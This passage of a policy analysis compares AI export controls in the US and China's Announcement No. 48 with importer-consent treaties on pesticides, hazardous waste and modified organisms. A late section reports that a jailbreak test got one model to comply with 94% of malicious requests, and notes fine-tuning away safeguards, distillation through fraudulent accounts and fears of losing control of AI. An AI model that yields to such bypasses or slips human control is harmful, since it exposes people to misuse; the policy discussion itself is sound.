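Very little else is publicly known about foreign governments' access. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its launch, so at least one ally had early access under the previous, informal arrangements. The June order, as Anthropic quoted it, made no exception for allied officials. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned trusted partners, but news reports did not establish whether they included any foreign government. A government that wants to examine an American model before its citizens use it therefore depends on the developer's goodwill, and perhaps on conditions it is not allowed to read.

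### China's Announcement No. 48

China had also been considering limits on foreign access to its models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other companies, and that the talks covered the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The proposal that came out in October was milder. It mainly concerns the transfer of technology out of China and leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models over a network.

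On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published *Announcement No. 48 of 2026*. They proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue that the country has used since 2001 to prohibit or restrict technology exports. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, and the rest concern biotechnology and solar power. Exporters may not send a prohibited technology abroad, but they can apply for a licence to export a restricted one.

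The thresholds are in an annex. *No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, sets out those for models and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Technology | What brings it under the draft | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Any size | Prohibited |
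| Model offered as a service after training on China's "important data" | Any size | Licence |
| Core technology of a large model | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ operations of computing; at least 2 trillion parameters (weights); capability among the top ten in the world | Licence |
| Agent that plans its own work | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the steps | Licence |
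| Agents that work together | At least 60 at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency | Licence |
| Agent that uses other software | At least 200 outside tools, with at least 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success when combining three or more | Licence |
| High-performance agent built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Meets the draft's performance criteria for agents | Prohibited |

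An agent also needs a licence if it meets every condition in a second, combined test. Outside the table, the draft would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. It also covers the design of AI processors and the fast connections that link them in large clusters.

The compute threshold for models is the one the US diffusion rule used for closed weights, but many models will probably reach the parameter threshold first. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token (fragment of text) in the training data, and many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less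 than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size. If it used all 2 trillion parameters for every token, the same training would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model would exceed both thresholds.

The top-ten test is harder to apply. A company knows how large its model is, but the model's rank depends on which comparison the ministries use and on what competitors have recently released. Rong puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the global top ten even though its 1.6 trillion parameters fall short of the size threshold. A model could also need a licence in March but not in June, if ten better models appeared in between.

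The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that foreign business would count as an export if it moved restricted technology out of China, according to *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Technology Catalogue*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026). No licence would be needed for small versions that run on a user's own device, or for use through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically in lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud.

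Suppose a Malaysian bank uses ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the Chinese company Baidu with more than 2 trillion parameters. Under the draft, the bank could keep sending requests to Baidu's machines. If it wanted to run ERNIE on its own servers, perhaps to keep customer data in Malaysia, Baidu would need a Chinese licence. The US order of June, by contrast, cut off ordinary use over a network. Under a similar rule, the bank would lose the service even if no one had proposed to move the weights.

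The bank's government has no formal part in either decision. The Chinese ministries consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the draft, then invited public comments, which Malaysia could presumably have submitted.

China presents its controls as neutral between countries. *What the "Chinese AI Ban" Is About*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, contrasts them with American rules that sort countries into groups. The two systems do differ in this way, but the ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A licence decision can also still depend on the destination, even though the catalogue does not distinguish between countries.

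### Registration and open-weight releases

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately, on 16 October. It requires companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and to register exports that had begun but were not complete. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses its use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Exporters must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal.

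The case of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, probably influenced the provision on foreign control. Meta agreed to buy the company that December for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. Rong sees the case as an important reason for the new controls. Under the registration duty, officials would learn of such a sale beforehand instead of having to undo it.

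Registration, which is not a licence, is meant to let the ministry learn what companies want to export and guard against possible risks, according to a ministry spokesperson in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had both registered by 25 October and gone on to complete open releases and licensing deals abroad. This suggests that registration is quick, at least for prominent companies in the week when foreign customers were most nervous, but Yuyuan Tantian is an account with an interest in calming those customers.

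The proposed controls exempt open weights that a developer has already published. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their published versions can keep circulating, as can DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The exemption does not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Future open releases above the thresholds would need a licence, which the ministry says it would grant more or less on filing.

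Even with automatic licensing, a developer would have to file before publishing, which is the only point at which a government can stop an open release. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the supply of open models but was making clear that it could. The draft supports that reading, since officials could later end automatic approval for models they considered too capable to give away and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

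The public comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries are not known to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the thresholds and the treatment of open releases could still change. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, Chinese developers must keep registering.

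## How importer consent works for chemicals, waste and modified organisms

Importer consent began with the trade in pesticides. In the 1970s, American companies could legally export many products they could not sell at home, and the buyer's government often did not know about the restriction. In 1976 about 30% of US pesticide exports, or 161 million pounds, were products that nobody could legally use in the United States. Brownstein's *A Policy Aground* (1980) attributes this figure to the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's audit office was then called.

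The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had never registered most of these pesticides. According to *Problems and Policy for Pesticide Exports to Less Developed Countries* (Hill, 1988), it had registered only about a fifth of them, then suspended or cancelled most of their uses once the dangers became apparent. That fifth would be roughly 32 million pounds, or 6% of all pesticide exports. A company might leave a pesticide unregistered because no American farmer grew the crop it protected, so the 30% figure probably overstates the trade in products that regulators had found unsafe.

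An unregistered pesticide could still be very dangerous. The American company Velsicol made leptophos, an insecticide that damages the nervous system, only for export. Hill writes that Velsicol shipped more than 3 million pounds to thirty countries in 1975, over half of it to Egypt, which had no procedure for regulating pesticides. In December 1976 the Washington Post reported illness and deaths in rural Egyptian families and the deaths of more than 1,000 water buffalo.

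Consumer goods caused similar scandals. In April 1977 the United States banned children's sleepwear treated with Tris, a flame retardant that causes cancer. *Prior Informed Consent* (Mehri, 1988) reports that companies kept exporting the garments for more than a year and sent about 2.4 million to Asia, Africa and South America.

The GAO reported in *Better Regulation of Pesticide Exports and Pesticide Residues in Imported Food* (1979) that the EPA had not told other governments which pesticides it had suspended, cancelled or restricted. The GAO was also worried about American consumers, because residues of the same pesticides could return to the United States on imported food.

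Some critics wanted the exporting countries to stop such sales. A Kenyan minister, J. C. Kiano, told a 1977 meeting of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) that companies should not export a product unless it had been fully tested, certified and widely used in its country of origin (Berk 1980, *Hazardous Products*). But a pesticide that is too risky for one country may be worth using in another. In a country with malaria, DDT may save more people than it poisons. A US House committee concluded in 1978 that the United States was responsible for the safety of what it sold abroad but had to respect other countries' right to judge their own conditions.

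### Carter's order and Reagan's revocation

The Carter administration spent more than two years on a policy for these exports. A draft from August 1980 largely kept the existing notices to foreign governments and added export licences for a small number of extremely hazardous products. Each product would have gone through several reviews before it needed a licence.

Du Pont and other companies objected that the policy would reduce US exports and warned that they might move production abroad. The United Steelworkers wanted strict export controls on every banned or significantly restricted substance. Angela Blackwell, a lawyer for a coalition of public-interest groups, objected to relying on notices. She pointed out that the government had banned these products at home because it thought a warning would not protect Americans, yet it proposed to give foreigners only a warning.

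Government lawyers also disagreed about whether the president had the power to require licences. The US Trade Representative's general counsel argued that seven safety statutes expressly permitted the exports. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel replied in *Limitations on Presidential Authority to Control Export of Certain Hazardous Substances* (1980) that the statutes merely exempted exports from domestic standards. The president could therefore restrict the exports under the Export Administration Act of 1979, but he had to justify the restrictions by American foreign policy interests, even if they were meant to protect Egyptian farmers.

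President Carter signed Executive Order 12264 on 15 January 1981, five days before leaving office. According to Mehri, it set up a uniform notification system and required licences for "extremely hazardous substances" that seriously threatened health or the environment, and for exports that threatened US foreign policy interests. Multinational Monitor (1992), a magazine that campaigned against such exports, adds that the Commerce Department would have granted a licence only if the importing country, once fully informed, did not object. If so, the most dangerous products would have needed both a US licence and, in effect, the importing country's consent.

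President Reagan revoked the order on 17 February, 33 days after Carter signed it, so the licensing scheme had almost no time to affect any shipment. Reagan's *Executive Order 12290* (1981) is a single sentence, which gives its purpose as carrying out the Export Administration Act "with the minimum regulatory burden".

In 1982 the secretaries of commerce and state proposed going further by ending the requirement to alert foreign governments to shipments of banned products, according to *Reagan to U.S. Exporters* (Scherr, 1982). Congress, by contrast, found in *Public Law 99-64* (1985) that export controls imposed for foreign policy purposes should give "special emphasis" to hazardous goods banned or severely restricted in the United States. But this finding did not itself require a licence for any product.

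Carter's order would have had limited reach even if it had survived. Hill reports that Velsicol kept exporting leptophos from Panama and Mexico after a ban, and that when Colombia banned it too, the company moved its remaining stock to another free-trade zone and sold it to nearby countries. According to Brownstein, a leader of Carter's task force said that Japan and the major Western European exporters did not support even the American proposal. Covering all exporters would require an international agreement.

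### From voluntary consent to binding treaties

Writers in the 1980s used "consent" loosely. Under what Hill calls "informed consent", the recipient government receives the exporter's safety information, but the shipment can leave without that government's approval. Under "prior consent", the government decides before the goods arrive whether to accept them. The procedure that became known as prior informed consent requires both the information and the decision.

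Consumer groups and environmentalists supported importer consent as a compromise between banning exports and simply notifying the importing country. The National Agricultural Chemicals Association, an American industry group, called it "inherently impractical, burdensome, and bureaucratic". Mehri thought it was the best available approach but admitted it would not solve every problem, partly because many recipient governments had too few staff to judge what they were being offered.

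Malaysia had this problem with paraquat, a very poisonous weedkiller. Mehri cites a Malaysian environmental group's figure of more than 1,200 paraquat deaths, including suicides, between 1980 and the mid-1980s. Malaysia's Pesticides Board had nevertheless registered it for general use, and its chairman said in 1986 that the board lacked the expertise and equipment to study the effects of widespread pesticide use. A right to refuse imports would not have helped while the board was approving them. Malaysia banned paraquat from 2020.

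The first international rules were voluntary. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) issued a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and UNEP followed with guidelines on the chemicals trade in 1987. According to the Rotterdam Convention's history of its negotiations, the two organisations added a consent procedure to both documents in 1989. Governments could then tell the UN whether they would accept a listed chemical, but no treaty obliged exporting states to respect the answer.

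At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments called for a binding version of the voluntary consent procedure for chemicals by 2000. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998 and agreed to follow its procedure voluntarily until it entered into force in 2004. According to the convention's overview, the older voluntary procedure ended on 24 February 2006.

Hazardous waste had a binding treaty sooner, the Basel Convention, which governments adopted in March 1989. In 1988, Nigerians had discovered thousands of drums of toxic Italian waste in the port town of Koko, one of several scandals that turned African governments against the trade. The Cartagena Protocol, an addition to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, followed in 2000. It covers living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds, traded between countries.

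| | Rotterdam Convention | Basel Convention | Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Listed pesticides and industrial chemicals | Hazardous and certain other wastes | Living modified organisms |
| In force since | 2004 | 1992 | 2003 |
| Parties, approximately | 165 | 190 | 170 |
| When the recipient decides | Once for each chemical, with the option of changing its answer | Before each shipment, or before a series lasting up to a year | Before the first shipment of an organism for release into the environment |

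All three treaties use a list or definition to identify the hazard and require the recipient to be informed before it decides whether to consent. Each party names an authority to handle these communications, so an exporter cannot claim to have consent from an official in the wrong ministry. The treaties also rely on the exporting state to enforce the rules on companies in its jurisdiction, although the recipient can stop goods at its border.

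The United States belongs to none of the three treaties. It signed the Basel and Rotterdam conventions but never ratified them, and it is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, so it cannot join the Cartagena Protocol. American companies must still obey the import laws of the countries they sell to, but the United States has no duty under these treaties to hold back a shipment.

### The Rotterdam Convention

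The Rotterdam procedure usually begins with national bans. A party that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment must notify the treaty's secretariat within 90 days of the measure taking effect. Once parties in at least two of the treaty's seven world regions have sent complete notifications, a committee of government-appointed experts examines the evidence and decides whether to recommend the chemical for listing.

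A developing country can also propose a pesticide formulation that is causing problems under its conditions of use, even if no country has banned it. This route is useful where farmers cannot afford protective clothing or read the label, because a formulation that a trained worker can spray fairly safely in Denmark may poison a farmer in Burkina Faso.

The conference of the parties then decides whether to add the chemical to Annex III, the treaty's list. Listing requires consensus, so any party can block it. The conference has discussed chrysotile asbestos since 2006 without listing it, because producers such as Russia and Kazakhstan oppose the listing. In 2023 a group of countries proposed an amendment that would let a three-quarters majority place blocked chemicals in a separate annex, but the conference did not adopt it.

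Listing a chemical requires every party to decide whether to accept future imports of it, but does not ban it. The secretariat gives them a document to use in deciding, which summarises the hazards, existing bans and possible alternatives. Each party has nine months to answer yes, no, or yes with conditions. It may instead send an interim answer, for example if it needs more time or information.

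A party that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every country, including states outside the treaty, and must also stop producing it for domestic use, though local factories may still make it for export. Any conditions the party places on imports must also apply to local producers. Without these rules, a government could use a health treaty to protect a local factory from foreign competition or to punish one supplier in a political dispute.

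The secretariat publishes the answers every six months. An exporting state must pass them on to its companies and make sure its exporters comply within six months of publication.

If a party does not answer, exporting states must hold back shipments of the chemical for one year, starting six months after the secretariat first reports the missing answer. Shipments may still go ahead if the chemical is registered in the recipient state, if the recipient has used or imported it before without banning it, or if the exporter obtains explicit consent from the recipient's authority. The rule therefore gives a country that does not answer fairly good protection against an unfamiliar chemical but little against one that its farmers already use.

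Importing states have weaker protection against chemicals that are not on the list. When a party exports a chemical that it has banned or severely restricted, it must notify the recipient state before the first shipment after the ban or restriction, and then before the first shipment in each calendar year. The recipient should acknowledge the notice, but the shipment can go ahead without its consent. This is close to the notification system that Blackwell criticised in 1980.

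### One pesticide from listing to refusal

The European Union and several African countries had restricted carbosulfan, an insecticide that breaks down into carbofuran, another hazardous insecticide. Those restrictions satisfied the two-region test. The conference first considered carbosulfan in 2017, the year it listed carbofuran, but did not reach consensus on listing carbosulfan until its latest meeting, in spring 2025. At that meeting, it also listed certain concentrated formulations of the insecticide fenthion and again failed to agree on chrysotile asbestos and concentrated liquid paraquat.

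Suppose governments received the guidance document on carbosulfan in October 2025. Malaysia's authority would have until July 2026 to answer. If it refused all imports because it found that farmers have safer alternatives, Malaysia would also have to stop local companies from making carbosulfan for Malaysian farms.

The secretariat publishes the refusal in December 2026. India, a party to the treaty, has until June 2027 to make its exporters comply. If a company in Mumbai books a 20-tonne shipment of the chemical to Malaysia in July, the Indian authorities must stop the shipment from leaving. The treaty requires shipping documents to carry the chemical's specific customs code where one exists, which makes the shipment easier to identify.

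If a Mumbai exporter had shipped the cargo in March 2027, India would not yet have breached this duty. Malaysia could still have turned the cargo away under its own law, if its ban was already in force. Malaysia might also have to catch a later cargo that the Indian authorities had missed, because the Rotterdam Convention, unlike the Basel Convention, has no duty to take back a failed or illegal shipment. A refusal under the treaty therefore adds a check in India, but Malaysia still needs customs officers who can recognise the chemical.

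If Malaysia never answered, India would have to stop carbosulfan exports there from June 2027 to June 2028, unless an exception applied. One exception would let the Mumbai company keep shipping if Malaysian farmers had used the insecticide before and the government had not banned it. A government that wants to keep out a pesticide its farmers have already used must therefore say so.

### The Basel Convention

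The Basel Convention requires the importing country to decide much more often, because two containers of waste from the same exporter may hold very different things. To ship the retired server from Malaysia to Belgium, the seller notifies the authorities in Belgium and any transit state through Malaysia's competent authority. Belgium can consent, attach conditions, refuse or ask for more information.

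Even with written consent, the shipment cannot leave until Malaysia confirms that the seller has a contract with the Belgian recycler that specifies environmentally sound treatment. The treaty sets no deadline for Belgium's answer, but a transit state should answer within 60 days.

The authorities can approve a series of regular shipments for up to a year if the same kind of waste goes to the same recycler along the same route. If the Malaysian company retired servers every month, it could file one application instead of twelve. Each shipment would still need its own movement document, which everyone who takes charge of the waste must sign. The recycler must report when the waste arrives and when its treatment is complete, so the exporting state can notice if a container disappears on the way.

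Suppose the Belgian recycler closes while the container is at sea. The shipment was legal but can no longer be completed under the contract. Once Belgium has informed Malaysia and the secretariat, there are normally 90 days to find another environmentally sound solution. If none is found, Malaysia must ensure that the seller takes the waste back. If the seller had lied about the contents, the 30-day period for illegal shipments would apply instead.

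Parties can extend Basel's coverage more easily than Rotterdam's. A waste counts as hazardous if it is covered by the treaty's lists of waste categories and hazardous characteristics, such as toxicity, or if the law of the exporting, importing or transit state defines it as hazardous. The conference of the parties can change the lists by a three-quarters vote if it cannot reach consensus, so a single party cannot block a new entry for everyone. A party that objects can decline to be bound by the entry.

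Parties generally may not trade in covered waste with countries outside the treaty. The main exception is for trade under separate agreements that do not weaken the treaty's environmental protections, and the United States relies on such agreements for much of its waste trade. The restriction gives exporters a reason to want their country to join the treaty, or at least to have an agreement with its members.

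In some cases the recipient's consent does not count. Since December 2019, the Ban Amendment has prohibited parties that ratified it and belong to a group of mostly rich countries from exporting hazardous waste outside that group. Belgium belongs to the group and Malaysia does not, so Belgium could not send Malaysia a hazardous server for recycling even if Malaysia lifted its own ban on electronic waste. Supporters of the amendment feared that poor countries would agree to take dangerous waste for money, so they asked exporting states to refuse on those countries' behalf.

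### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol requires the importing country's consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment. Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell genetically modified eucalyptus seedlings to a Malaysian plantation. Both countries are parties to the protocol, so Brazil must notify Malaysia in writing or require the company to do so. Brazilian law must also make the company responsible for the accuracy of the information it provides.

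The notification describes the tree, the inserted genes, the intended use and the results of any existing risk assessment. Malaysia should acknowledge it within 90 days and say whether it will use its own approval procedure or the protocol's. Under the protocol's procedure, Malaysia has 270 days from receipt to approve the seedlings, refuse them, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Time spent waiting for that information does not count. Missing either deadline does not amount to consent, although Malaysia may choose in advance to let a shipment proceed if at least 90 days pass without a response.

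Malaysia must base its decision on a risk assessment, but it can make the company carry it out or pay for it. The assessors first ask which new characteristics could cause harm, for example whether the trees might spread into nearby forest or pass their genes to related plants. They then estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be, and judge whether Malaysia could manage the risk. If important facts are missing, they can ask for more studies or propose measures such as a small monitored trial.

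The protocol allows a country to refuse an import even when the science is uncertain. Malaysia's government could ban the eucalyptus seedlings to avoid possible harm when nobody knows how far their pollen would travel in the country's climate. Supporters argue that a government should not have to wait for damage before it can act. Exporters worry that a government could always find another unanswered question and use it to protect its own growers. The protocol limits this somewhat by requiring a scientifically sound assessment, and under its assessment rules, missing knowledge does not necessarily indicate any particular level of risk.

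Malaysia must give reasons if it refuses or attaches conditions. It can change its decision when new scientific information appears, and Brazil or the company can ask for a review on the same grounds. If Malaysia approves the seedlings, it also decides how the approval applies to later shipments, so the company does not normally repeat the full procedure for each one.

Most trade in modified organisms is outside this procedure because it consists of soybeans, maize and other crops for food, animal feed or processing. A party that approves such a crop for domestic use must report the approval to a shared database within 15 days, and other countries can restrict imports under their own laws. The consent procedure also excludes organisms in transit and those for use in contained facilities such as laboratories. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of modified crops, have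 not joined the protocol.

An organism can also cross a border without anyone shipping it. In 2024 the parties welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of organisms with engineered gene drives, which make a chosen gene spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance. If one country released mosquitoes with a gene drive, they could fly into a neighboring country without anyone asking its government for consent. The protocol requires a party to notify and consult affected states when it learns of a release that may lead to a harmful unintentional crossing, but by then those states may no longer be able to keep the mosquitoes out.

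## The case for leaving the decision with the supplier state

Defenders of export licensing want the supplier state to decide because a country that lets in AI chips or a powerful model may not suffer the resulting harm. People can use them to attack another country's computers or develop weapons to use against it. Importer consent works best when the country that accepts a hazard would also suffer the harm, as when a government that lets in a dangerous pesticide has to deal with poisoned farmers.

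Supporters of supplier control argue that the gravest harms from AI would fall on the supplier and on third states, and that a recipient seeking the technology for a dangerous purpose will consent to the transfer. They also argue that the supplier knows most about the product, and that governments must act before a transfer because nobody can recall model weights once others have copied them.

US officials have made most of these claims in their rules. Some researchers have compared AI chips with nuclear material and proposed limiting their spread in similar ways. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies much of the same reasoning to China. The order that cut off foreign access to the company's own newest models followed in June.

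### Harm to third states

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its 2025 diffusion rule partly by citing US intelligence officials' assessment that AI models could support cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance, and could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" who wanted weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give a beginner a laboratory procedure and then help work out why an attempt had failed.

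If someone misused such a model, the victims could live in any country. Suppose Malaysia consented to import one, and someone there used it to make a pathogen that spread to Thailand and India. Neither country would have had a say in Malaysia's decision, even under a procedure like the Rotterdam Convention's.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, worry about a still wider harm, that people could permanently lose control of the most powerful AI systems. If that happened, it would matter little which government had agreed to host the computers.

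Anthropic gives a more immediate example. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

These examples show a weakness in recipient consent, since the recipient has no particular reason to consider anyone else's safety. But a supplier's licence corrects this only where the supplier's interests match those of the country at risk. Suppose a government friendly to Washington wants chips to help it spy on a poorer neighbour. US officials might refuse because they fear a regional conflict, or approve because they need that government's help elsewhere, but the neighbour has no vote either way.

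Even close allies can lose access. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that export controls can "create a kind of international nonproliferation regime to a degree". But he called the situation in June "insane", because Canadians could not use the newest American models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models reach China.

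### Recipients that want the dangerous use

The consent treaties assume that the importing government wants to avoid the hazard. This is usually true of pesticides and waste, where the harm is a side effect of something useful or profitable. But a government may buy a weapon or a surveillance system because of the harm it can do.

Anthropic makes this argument about China. According to its paper, the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech, hack foreign companies and monitor ethnic minorities, and its military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The company also argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, a limit that powerful AI could remove. If so, asking such a government to consent to a chip shipment would not protect anyone from these uses.

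Most recipients are not in this position, as Thailand's cooperative response to the November rule suggests. The claim is therefore a much stronger argument for refusing certain governments and users than for giving a supplier a veto over everyone.

Defenders of wider controls answer that a well-meaning government may still fail to control who uses the chips. Anthropic points to US prosecutors' charges that a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The host governments presumably allowed those data centres to operate, so their consent did not prevent the Chinese access to chips that the US government feared.

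From Malaysia's point of view, though, renting computers to Alibaba may be ordinary business that harms no Malaysian. The two governments can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether anything dangerous has happened, and under supplier licensing the supplier state's view prevails.

Anthropic prefers that result. It argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will influence whether the technology is safe and "whose interests it ultimately serves", and that responsibility should rest with democratically elected governments. But Malaysians do not elect the US government, so the argument is stronger for keeping chips from the Chinese military than for letting Washington decide what a Malaysian university may buy.

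### What the supplier knows

With chips, the supplier state usually knows more than the recipient. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models his proposals on the international nuclear agency and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain are each carried out by only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government with authority over the few companies in the AI supply chain can find out what they make and who buys it.

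Recipient states may struggle to assess AI as well as the supplier can. Malaysia's Pesticides Board lacked the expertise to study the effects of a weedkiller that farmers were already using, and an advanced AI model would be much harder to assess.

But suppliers also have trouble assessing models. Schneider contrasted AI models with fighter jets, whose range, speed and missiles are known years before a government decides who may buy them. Even a thousand testers may not discover what a model can do once many more people have access. Belfield writes that "we often learn of AI capabilities only after the system is trained", or even after its release. Anthropic's long testing of Fable 5, for example, did not prevent the June dispute over the model's safeguards.

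Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities cannot catch kinds of failure nobody has thought of. They and Belfield would therefore base controls on the computing power used to train a model, which officials can measure in advance. Such controls are easier to apply, but computing power is a weaker indicator of danger, since two models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities.

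A supplier state's superior knowledge of an AI model doesn't settle who should decide. The supplier could share its test results and leave the choice to the recipient, much as the Rotterdam Convention does with chemicals. It would have to withhold some details, because a full account of how to defeat the model's safeguards would help attackers. But the recipient also knows things the supplier doesn't, such as which hospitals and power companies plan to connect the model to their systems.

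### Acting before the transfer

A developer cannot recall published weights the way an exporting state can usually take back a shipment of hazardous waste that breaks the Basel rules. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open-weight models that a website can remove a model, but people who have downloaded it can still pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also train a model further to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

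NTIA also pointed out that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. A government that waited for evidence to justify restricting a model might therefore get it only after the model's release, when it would be too late. But a restriction does little good if equally capable models are already circulating, so NTIA thought officials should ask how much danger a new release would add.

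The diffusion rule reflected similar concerns. BIS (2025) warned that if an American cloud company helped a foreign developer train a model powerful enough to need an export licence, the weights might well leave the United States without one "due to their digital nature". It told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model. The Bureau also used its control over chips to claim licensing power over the weights of controlled models that foreigners had trained abroad on those chips.

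Open-weight models are perhaps the best argument for supplier control. If Malaysia agreed to an open release and Indonesia refused, Indonesians could still download the model. Only the state with authority over the developer can stop the release for everyone.

For transfers other than open weights, the need to act early does not show that the supplier should decide, because the recipient can also decide before shipment. Under the Rotterdam and Basel conventions, the exporting state holds back the goods until the recipient has decided. The United States could similarly hold back a server until Malaysia agreed to receive it. Releasing open weights this way would require almost every country's agreement, and a single refusal could block the release for the whole world.

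Current US policy does not fit this argument well. The November 2026 rule removed the licence requirement for weights, and the government's review of new models excludes open-weight ones. American licensing therefore concentrates on chips, which are easier to count and trace but which a government could in principle also recover.

Al Ramiah and colleagues still favour controlling chips, because it lets governments act before anyone trains a dangerous model. They acknowledge that better training methods will keep reducing the computing power a capable model needs, so officials would have to revise any threshold regularly. Belfield says his proposals would become much less attractive if progress depended less heavily on computing power, or if developers became much better at spreading training over many sites.

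Users can also copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary use, without the weights crossing the border. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American developers and training their own models on the answers they collected, a practice known as distillation. To prevent this, a supplier would have to keep watching its customers after giving them access.

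### What the supplier does with its lead

Anthropic also argues that supplier control would make AI development safer by slowing China down. It wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects that in a closer race, companies would release models without sensible precautions and governments would avoid regulation for fear of falling behind.

McGuire argued that a large lead would give officials time to write careful rules and correct their mistakes. He recalled that the Biden administration spent a year discussing the diffusion rule, which dealt only with the international part of the problem.

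Anthropic supports its case with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic reports that a test of the more recent Kimi K2.5 found a similar pattern for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

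However, an export licence does not oblige the supplier to use its lead for safety. An American company with an extra year could spend it on a more powerful and less predictable model, and the Commerce Department would have no export to refuse. If people then lost control of that model in an American data centre, Malaysians could be in as much danger as if it had happened in China.

The researchers who favour non-proliferation recognise this problem. Belfield would let companies, including those in the United States, gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted government oversight. His proposed Secure Chips Agreement would set a similar condition for importing countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a worldwide limit on training. Both proposals use export controls, but they would restrict suppliers at home much more than US chip licensing does, so they only weakly support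 leaving everything to the supplier's judgement.

### Commercial and political motives

Recipients also have reason to doubt that a supplier is thinking only about danger. The US export-control statute of 2018 treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. This makes some sense because a country that falls behind in chipmaking may be unable to control chips at all. But it also lets officials describe almost any advantage for American industry as a security benefit.

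The United States had cited national security for refusing sales of H200 chips to China. But when it relaxed its policy in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) linked the change to President Trump's announcement the previous month that approved sales would strengthen national security.

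The government also expected to make money. Loveless's law-firm commentary, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, puts the US share at 25%. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the new policy coincided with higher US tariffs on chips in the same performance range. The payment does not reduce the risk of China having the chips, so revenue probably had some influence on the decision.

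Licensing can favour the supplier's companies in third countries too. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reported that the November rule's exemption for American-owned data centres could give US cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. Even a careful Thai operator has to compete with a rival that does not need to wait for a licence, though the US government may believe American companies are less likely to divert chips.

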